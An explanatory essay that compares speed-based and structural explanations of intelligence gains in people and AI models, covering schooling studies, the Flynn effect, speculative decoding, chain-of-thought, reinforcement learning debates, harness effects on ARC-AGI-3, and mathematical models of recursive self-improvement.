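Guerra-Carrillo, Katovich and Bunge (2017), in *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*, found a similar contrast in 196,388 users of a brain-training website, with education more strongly related to reasoning than to processing speed. However, the researchers did not know how able the users had been before their education, and users of such a website are not typical of the population.

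### Classes for adults

Studies of adult education might show whether learning can affect reasoning after people leave school. Takeuchi and Kawashima (2023), in *Effects of adult education on cognitive function and risk of dementia*, followed middle-aged and older people in the UK for about nine years. Those who were attending a class at least once a week at the start kept their fluid reasoning scores almost unchanged, while the others' scores declined slightly. The difference was 0.17 points on the test, equivalent to about 1.2 IQ points. Reactions slowed by 56 milliseconds in those who took classes and 59 in the others, which was not a significant difference.

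The study does not clearly show that classes help reasoning but not speed. The difference in reaction time favoured classes and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The benefit was 0.08 standard deviations for reasoning and 0.03 for speed, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish that one is larger than the other.

People also chose whether to attend. Takeuchi and Kawashima adjusted for earlier scores, income, health and genetic risk of dementia, but people who enrol may be more curious or have more friends, and either could help them keep their abilities. In *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) concluded from many long-term studies that people with more schooling start adulthood with higher abilities but decline at about the same rate as others. If years of schooling do not slow decline, a weekly class would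 have to work in some other way.

### The Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, people in many countries scored higher on intelligence tests than people of the same age had scored a generation earlier. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. According to Brinch and Galloway, Norwegian men drafted in 1968 scored about 10 IQ points higher than those drafted in 1954, and the rise slowed after 1968. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* (2020) reports a rise of about 1.4 points per decade at age 11.

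More schooling explains part of the rise. Norwegian men born in 1958 had on average 0.4 years more schooling than those born in 1950. If each extra year of schooling adds 3.7 points, this would add 1.5 points, nearly all of the 1.6-point rise between the two groups. The earlier rise is harder to explain this way, because a gain of 10 points would have required 2.7 extra years of schooling in only 14 years.

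Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, in which scores rose more across generations on tests with lower g loadings. As with schooling, the gains were uneven, which suggests they do not come simply from a rise in g.

### Whether later generations are faster

If people score higher because they think faster, later generations should also do better on tests of speed. Nettelbeck and Wilson (2004) compared children at an Australian primary school in 2001 with children at the same school in 1981. The later group scored higher on a vocabulary test, but their inspection times were no shorter. This shows that scores can rise without a gain in speed. However, vocabulary depends heavily on learning, so the result is compatible with the speed theory.

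In 2013, Michael Woodley, Jan te Nijenhuis and Raegan Murphy compared simple reaction times from 14 studies carried out between 1889 and 2004 and concluded that people have become slower since Victorian times. From this slowing they estimated that general intelligence (g) has fallen by about 14 IQ points, even though test scores have risen.

Critics, including Yulia Dodonova and Yury Dodonov, replied that the studies differed too much in their equipment and procedures for such a comparison. The oldest data come from Francis Galton, who tested visitors to his London laboratory with a mechanical device. Delays in a modern computer's screen and keyboard can add tens of milliseconds, so reaction times could appear to rise even if people had not changed. Galton's visitors had also paid to take part and were not a random sample of Victorians.

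Even if people have become slower, the estimate of a 14-point loss does not follow. It uses a correlation among people at one time to predict a change over more than a century. The researchers had also corrected that correlation upwards. With the correlation of −0.22 that Sheppard and Vernon found for simple reaction time, the same slowing would imply a much smaller loss.

*Cohort Differences in Cognitive Aging in the Longitudinal Aging Study Amsterdam* (Brailean, Huisman and colleagues, 2016) points the other way. This Dutch study compared 705 people born between 1920 and 1930 with 646 born between 1931 and 1941, all aged 65 to 75 when first tested. The later-born group was 0.25 standard deviations faster, and still 0.13 faster after the researchers adjusted for education. It was also 0.16 standard deviations better at matrix puzzles, but this lead shrank to a statistically insignificant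 0.04 after the same adjustment.

In this study, education could account for the gain in reasoning but only about half of the gain in speed. However, the speed test was a coding task in which people named matching symbols aloud. They didn't need to write quickly, but people used to symbols and tests may still have had an advantage. The study did not measure reaction time or inspection time. Roughly half of the later-born group's lead in speed disappeared within six years because that group declined faster. Other studies reviewed by Brailean and colleagues have mixed results on whether later generations are faster at all.

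### Learned skills or a different mind

Schooling could raise scores in several ways without changing cognitive structure. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite a review by Stephen Ceci, which suggested that schools teach material that appears in the tests, train ways of thinking such as abstract reasoning, and help children concentrate and control themselves. Flynn also emphasized habits of thought. He argued that someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas people today say that both are mammals, which is the answer the test rewards. Classifying things this way is a strategy people can learn, not a change in cognitive structure.

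A larger working memory would be better evidence of a structural change. In the Scottish study, the three tests of working memory capacity showed three of the four smallest gains from schooling, 0.4 to 1.0 points per year, and even these may partly reflect ability that the test at age 11 missed. This is some evidence against a large increase in capacity that lasts until age 70.

The Flynn effect might still include a structural change, since better nutrition and health could affect how children's brains grow. In Guatemala City, taller pupils had higher IQ scores, and this link was stronger among pupils shorter than average. Nutrition may partly explain the link. But the study did not measure brains or show that nutrition caused the rise in scores across generations.

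A learned strategy and a structural change could both raise scores without making anyone faster, so the lack of a clear gain in reaction or inspection time does not distinguish between them. Learned skills explain the schooling results more simply, since they also account for the uneven gains and the small changes in working memory. The results show that people can improve even on matrix puzzles without reacting faster, but not whether becoming faster would also improve their scores.

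## Speed and structure in AI models

A drug or a year of school changes many things about a person at once, so it is hard to tell whether a gain came from speed. Engineers can change an AI model's speed and nothing else. They can also change how many steps the model takes, what it has learned or what it can remember.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

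### Writing faster with the same probabilities

A model normally has to write its tokens in order, because each one depends on those before it. Checking is quicker, since the model can calculate probabilities for several proposed tokens at once. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains how speculative decoding uses this: a draft model that needs little compute proposes several tokens, and the full-size target model checks them all in a single pass.

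Suppose the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it probability p. If p is at least q, the software keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token. According to *Accelerate Speculative Decoding with Sparse Computation in Verification* (2025), it picks only from tokens for which p is greater than q, with chances proportional to p − q.

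For example, suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no". The target model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and the draft model gives it 50%. Half the time the draft model proposes "yes", which the software always keeps. The other half it proposes "no", which the software keeps 60% of the time (0.3/0.5), so "no" appears in 30% of all cases. In the remaining 20% of cases, the software replaces "no" with "yes". "Yes" therefore appears 70% of the time, just as it would if the target model worked alone.

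If the software keeps each draft token with probability a, and a draft has K tokens, each pass of the target model produces (1 − a^(K+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. With five draft tokens and a = 0.8, that is 3.7 tokens. If writing the draft takes half as long as one pass, the text appears about 2.5 times faster, which fits the two- to threefold gains that *DiFR* (2025) describes as common. With a poor draft model and a = 0.2, each pass produces only 1.25 tokens, and the text appears more slowly than it would without a draft. The probabilities of the final text are the same in both cases.

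Speculative decoding is therefore a pure speed-up. Like a uniform speed-up in a person, it does not change the expected score on an untimed test. Some variants check the draft only approximately, so they can change the answers as well as the speed. *Speeding up Speculative Decoding via Sequential Approximate Verification* (2025) distinguishes these variants from those that check the draft exactly.

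In people, the effect of faster thinking depends on whether forgetting speeds up too. A language model loses earlier text when the text becomes too long, not after a set time. Running it faster does not let it complete more steps before losing information, so Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism has no counterpart in language models.

### Problems that need one step after another

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many dependent steps they can carry out before answering. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Sudoku. Several people can share the work on an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in independently, but extra helpers make little difference on a hard one, where each number depends on others.

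*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the main theoretical results, which compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. If the transformer first writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

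Written steps help because the model reads each token back in before it produces the next one. A model with 64 layers that answers immediately has to compute the answer in 64 layers. If it writes 500 tokens first, the calculation can run through 32,000 layers in a row.

These results show what some transformer could do, but not what a model will learn in training. Liu and colleagues also assume that some problems computers can solve in a reasonable time have no fast parallel solution. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Even a problem that is serial in general may have shortcuts in most of the cases people care about, or an approximate answer that is good enough.

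The number of written steps matters too. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) considers a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling of the input adds the same small number of steps. This is too few to lift the limit. Adding layers at the same rate probably does lift it, since a transformer can then work out, for example, whether a route connects two points in a network. Making the layers wider is far less efficient.

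Adding layers is a structural change. Writing out steps leaves the network unchanged but runs it for longer, much as a person can get further with a problem on paper than in their head. Neither makes the model faster, and writing out steps delays the answer. Faster hardware helps with serial problems only if the model uses the time saved to write more steps, because a model that answers immediately would give the same wrong answer sooner.

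### How much written reasoning helps

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three models with and without written reasoning. In the direct condition, a tight length limit left almost no room for intermediate steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two versions of Qwen-2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

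| Test | Smaller model, direct | Smaller model, with steps | Larger model, direct | Larger model, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 23.1 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 93.8 |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | 16.8 | 84.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 74.4 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 85.4 |

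Writing out reasoning steps more than doubled the maths scores but barely changed the scores on general knowledge and science. Within the tests, direct answers became less accurate as questions required more steps, while answers with written reasoning stayed about equally accurate. We would expect this if the written steps supply serial computation that a single pass lacks.

The results for the other tests are less clear. The models may have seen some of the science questions in training, and a score of 94.5% leaves little room to improve. In programming, the smaller model did much worse with written steps than without them. It also beat the larger model when neither used written steps, so the format of the answers may have affected the scores. The formal limit that inspired the study applies only to prompts far longer than anyone could write. The theory explains why written steps could help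 but did not predict these scores.

Other evidence also suggests the benefit is mostly confined to maths and logic. Kurtulush cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, who found that 95% of the gain on MMLU came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Longer reasoning is also not automatically better. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that, after training, wrote answers twice as long and used the word "Wait" about 19 times as often. Making the original model write words like "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the trained model's gains, so the content of the extra steps matters as well as their number.

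### New abilities or better odds

The longer answers came from training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, attempts a problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or speeds up its search for answers it could already find.

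Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

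| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but worse when both had many attempts. This pattern appeared in maths, programming and visual reasoning, with base models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one maths test, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training made models find correct answers more efficiently but did not give them new ways of reasoning.

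A base model might get the right answer by luck if it tries often enough, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also reported that base models assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, but that analysis used only two problems.

Even if they are right, the training is useful. A person with 256 different answers and no way to check them does not know which is correct. A model that usually succeeds on the first attempt is more helpful to that person, although it may have lost some rare solutions.

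Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the crossover but dispute what it means. On one maths test, standard training raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 64.5% to 77.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 96.2% to 93.0%. They point out that a model that solves a problem once in every eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256. More practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Training may therefore give a model some new abilities even when pass@256 falls.

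Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. They then designed a method that concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved. On a hard competition test, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's score.

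It is also hard to show that a problem was beyond the base model. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In principle, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, so the dispute is about how many attempts to allow before calling a problem out of reach.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The chance of getting every step of a solution right falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Without learning any new kind of step, the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

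Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that standard training rewards each attempt according to how much better it did than the group's average, so when every attempt scores zero, the model gets no signal about what to change. They therefore added worked solutions from a teacher for about 20 problems in each of three rounds. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas standard training lowered it by 0.5.

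This shows that training can take a model beyond what its base version could do, but some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a small model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models given ordinary reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 74% and 46%. These are average scores, so they do not show whether the base model could have solved the chains with more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that models trained on a number puzzle could build solutions with structures they had not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025),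 however, training improved separate maths skills but left scores near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new strategy.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a trained model's advantage depends on a few token choices. They had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. The base model's score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost matching the trained model's 19.3%. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once the trained model had supplied those few tokens.

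Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens had an even larger effect, bringing a base model close to its trained version. A short cue cannot teach a model mathematics, so in these cases training must have mainly brought out abilities that were already there.

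For small models with standard training, the evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. The evidence is less clear for the largest models, which may have had much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the ability could also have come from a larger network or more training text.

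On either view, training changes the strength of the network's connections, as learning does in a person, but leaves its layers the same. In people, this would count as a learned strategy, not a change in cognitive structure.

### The same model with a better memory

Developers can also change the software around a model, called the harness, without changing the model itself. The harness controls the model's memory and which tools it can use. A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much changing the harness can matter.

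ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so thinking faster cannot raise it directly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model. It also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at each reasoning level.

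| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the harness that gave it fuller memory. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Extra reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness, at least from low effort upwards, but hardly at all with the fuller memory, where Astra's score was already close to perfect. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did better with the fuller memory than it did at maximum effort without it.

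OpenAI had described the likely reason in July, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old text instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

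ARC Prize found that Astra also ran about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses. The model was the same, so the better memory made it both faster and more successful. This resembles the common-cause account of human intelligence. It shows that speed and ability can rise together without speed being the cause, but not that human brains work this way.

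The model still matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, since both scores come from the Standard harness. But a good harness can make up for a weaker model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, less than half of Astra's Standard score, and TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing every level does not guarantee a perfect score, because the score also depends on how many actions the model used.

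## Recursive self-improvement through faster research

A language model that runs faster gives the same answers sooner. This could still speed up progress if the model is doing AI research, because some of its answers would be ways to make computers faster. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In its simplest version, the systems improve only in speed. The argument goes as follows:

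1. AI systems can do the research that makes computers faster.
2. On faster computers, the same AI researchers finish the same work in less time.
3. They therefore reach the next gain in speed sooner than they reached the last one.
4. Each gain shortens the wait for the next, so progress accelerates.

No step in this argument requires a machine to become more intelligent. The researchers speed up uniformly, as Vinge's fast dog did, but unlike the dog they already have methods that make progress with more time. The argument assumes that the researchers speed up faster than improvements become harder to find, and that research consists mostly of thinking.

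### From Solomonoff to the speed explosion

An early mathematical version comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that it would double in two if there were twice as many computer scientists. People then spend a fixed sum each year on machines that work as computer scientists. The machines make computing cheaper, so next year's money buys more of them. In symbols:

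dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c stays at 1. R is the annual spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

According to Solomonoff, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because the feedback soon matters more than the budget. Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He doubted the assumption that costs would keep falling, because earlier falls had depended on new technologies such as the transistor.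 He still thought the community's capacity would very likely grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years.

Solomonoff's model adds researchers but does not make each one faster. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes a version based on speed from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' subjective time. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

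The philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, and he assumes that being faster does not in itself make a machine more intelligent. He also describes a combined case in which each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, if intelligence had a scale on which such a figure made sense. In this example, the gains in intelligence arrive faster because the machines' speed keeps growing.

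In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much each discovery has to add to computer speed for the process to run away. He used W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. W grows at a steady rate if people do the research, and at a rate proportional to V if computers do it.

| How speed depends on knowledge | Speed over time if people do the research | Speed over time if computers do the research |
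|---|---|---|
| V = W | Grows steadily | Grows exponentially |
| V = W² | Grows with the square of time | Reaches infinity in finite time |
| V = e^W | Grows exponentially | Reaches infinity in finite time |

Moravec thought the last row too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. The second row could apply if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers. He was surprised that so modest an assumption was enough.

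In a second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the exact threshold. If x grows at the rate x^p, it reaches infinity in finite time for any p above 1, but this takes a long time when p is only slightly above 1. If one unit of time is how long x would take to double at its starting pace, x reaches infinity after 1 unit when p is 2, after 10 when p is 1.1, and after 100 when p is 1.01. Runaway growth could therefore be too slow for anyone alive to notice.

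### When each doubling takes half as long

In Yudkowsky's series, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The table compares this with a case in which every doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

| Doublings | Speed | Time taken with no minimum | Time taken with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
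| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 5 | 32 | 3 years 10½ months | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 years minus 34 hours | 5 years 3 months |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 years minus 2 minutes | 7 years 9 months |

With no minimum time per doubling, the researchers would have about one minute to design, manufacture and install the chips for the twenty-first doubling. A three-month minimum prevents speed from becoming infinite and limits its rise over the first four years to 32-fold. That is still eight times the 4-fold rise human researchers would have achieved, and speed then grows 16-fold every year.

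In a 1998 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky said he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, and that the scenario was not plausible. Nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever, and the scenario left out increases in intelligence.

### Generation time and Ord's theorem

A minimum of any length, even one second, has the same effect. The philosopher Toby Ord generalizes this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that equations like Moravec's treat feedback as continuous, so every tiny gain contributes to the next one immediately. In practice, a new chip or a newly trained model cannot help with research until it is finished. Progress therefore comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round its generation time.

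Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount that round adds to the system's ability, A. Ord's theorem states that A grows without bound in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

The proof has two cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end. If the total is finite, infinitely many rounds fit into that time, and A passes every level as long as the gains have no upper limit.

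Even if each round of research is shorter than the last, the total time can grow without limit. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on shrink towards zero, but the first million take about 14 years and the total keeps growing. Rounds of 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on total only about 1.6 years, however many there are. This explains the difference Moravec found between V = W and V = W². The rounds follow the first series if the machines in round n are n times as fast as the first ones, and the second series if they are n² times as fast.

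Larger gains per round cannot make ability infinite in a finite time unless the rounds also get shorter. Suppose every round takes a year and adds A² to ability A, which starts at 2. Ability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after four years. The doubling time falls from about 230 days in the first year to 34 days in the fourth and keeps falling towards zero. Yet A is finite at every date, because only one round happens each year. Under the same rule in Moravec's continuous equation, A would become infinite within six months.

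Ord draws two conclusions from this. First, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is a rare special case in the continuous models but the normal case when feedback comes in rounds. Second, growth rates that rise from month to month do not show that growth will become infinite. He thinks generation times will probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. In that case, progress would move from exponential growth at a human pace, through a period of acceleration, to faster exponential growth at a machine pace, and finally level off.

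The theorem is little guide to how dramatic the next decade could be. Ord compares two processes, which we can start with A at 1. In the first, rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, … years, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the second, rounds shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and add only 1, ½, ⅓, … to A. Only the second reaches infinity, but it takes about 100 years. After ten years it has reached only about 11, whereas the first passes a number with more than 600 digits in little over two years. Ord warns that his result does not make recursive self-improvement safe, since a simple tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

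### Whether faster thinking speeds up research

Step 2 of the argument says that the same researchers finish the same work in less time on faster computers. This holds for the thinking, but research also involves building things and waiting for results. If a share e of each cycle goes on experiments that take as long as before, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of:

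1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

| Share of the cycle spent on experiments | Thinking 2 times as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experiments take 40% of a cycle, researchers who think 10 times faster complete the cycle only about 2.2 times faster, and even unlimited thinking speed can't make it more than 2.5 times faster. In Yudkowsky's series, 40% of the first two-year cycle is about ten months, so no later cycle can be shorter than that. The first three doublings of speed would arrive after 2, 3.4 and 4.5 years. Speed would have risen 4-fold after four years, the same as with no feedback, but 512-fold after ten years, compared with 32-fold without feedback.

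The calculation is too pessimistic if experiments speed up as well. Many AI experiments consist of training a model and measuring how well it does, so faster chips shorten both the thinking and the training, though factories still have to make the chips. Software that only makes a finished model write faster, such as speculative decoding, speeds up the AI researcher but not the training runs. Ord expects a round of improvement to take anywhere from seconds for the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips. He doubts that the shortest loops could continue alone for long, because each improves only a small part of the system.

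Fields differ in how much thinking speed limits their research. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where almost nothing else matters, with astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast might still wait just as long for a telescope. He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, researchers would run it around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do.

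This shows only that equipment is not the main limit at present. A laboratory that uses its instruments for eight hours a day could run three times as many experiments. Researchers who thought 10 times faster would soon use up that spare capacity, and a three-week experiment would still take three weeks. Yudkowsky replies that people would then invest in faster instruments, which they have had little reason to do while slow human brains were the limit. He also concedes that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, so the delay might hold back a rapid takeoff.

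Yudkowsky has a better argument for the value of speed, based on what he calls serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. When discoveries depend on earlier ones, extra researchers help less than extra time. Yudkowsky notes that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, and he thinks science in general gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. One of his readers suggested that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

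Computers can supply a great deal of serial depth. If people had exchanged one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, their conversation would contain about a trillion remarks in sequence. A processor from 2013 carries out about 100 times as many steps in a day, though each is far simpler than a remark. If Yudkowsky is right about serial depth, one AI researcher working 100 times faster would achieve more than 100 researchers working at normal speed.

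Even so, Yudkowsky doubted in 2013 that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected larger gains from better algorithms, and thought an AI system would be more likely to spread to more existing computers than to wait for a new generation of chips.

### Using faster computers and running on them

Researchers already use computers to design computers, but in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky argues that this feedback loop is weak. Without data from Intel, he guessed that if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chips would take about 19 months to double in power instead of 18. A reader, who also had no data from Intel, objected that engineers need modern computers to simulate new designs. Yudkowsky replied that they could link many old ones together for a small part of the company's income.

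The loop becomes strong only if the researchers run on the chips. Yudkowsky imagines a society of people who run as software, with robots and instruments that speed up as much as they do. After six doublings of chip speed, the society would progress 64 times as fast, measured in outside time. A problem that took the researchers ten years to solve would then delay progress by about eight weeks of outside time. He calls the scenario unrealistic, partly because somebody would soon try to make the minds more intelligent as well as faster.

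AI researchers would resemble this society more than they resemble Intel's engineers, but their instruments and factories would not keep pace. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much research labour, but the computing power for experiments stays the same. The paper estimates that software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a central value of 8. In the formula above, a 900-fold increase in thinking speed would make progress 8 times as fast if about 12% of the cycle could not be sped up.

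These figures rest largely on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated the overall acceleration at between 2-fold and 20-fold, with an average of 5-fold. When they estimated each source of acceleration separately, the average rose to 14-fold. The two averages differ by a factor of nearly three, so the estimates are probably not very precise.

The Forethought paper also estimates about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after the first jump. This would require better software to add to research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. The paper gives a similar chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The model assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety, and the paper says its exact numbers are not very reliable.

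### Measured effects on the pace of research

So far, AI has sped up individual tasks much more than finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the largest effect they found and more coding activity does not always mean faster coding. Still, the gap is what we would expect if testing, decisions and coordination between people now hold projects back.

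Anthropic similarly reported in 2026 a 52-fold speed-up on a task that involved improving training code, but found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Both findings can be true, because if such code took up 10% of a research cycle, running it 52 times faster would make the whole cycle only 11% faster. The pace of progress could still have increased by a smaller amount, and even a 50% increase would fit three years of progress into two.

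Neither result measures how long a full round of improvement takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps build. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report this, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A company's growth over a few months can look the same whether its rounds are about to become much shorter or are already almost as short as they can get.

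## Recursive self-improvement through better design

AI systems that do research finish the same work sooner on faster computers. They could use the time saved to design a better AI system, one that solves problems its predecessor could not. If the new system is also better at designing AI systems, improvements in design as well as speed could drive further progress.

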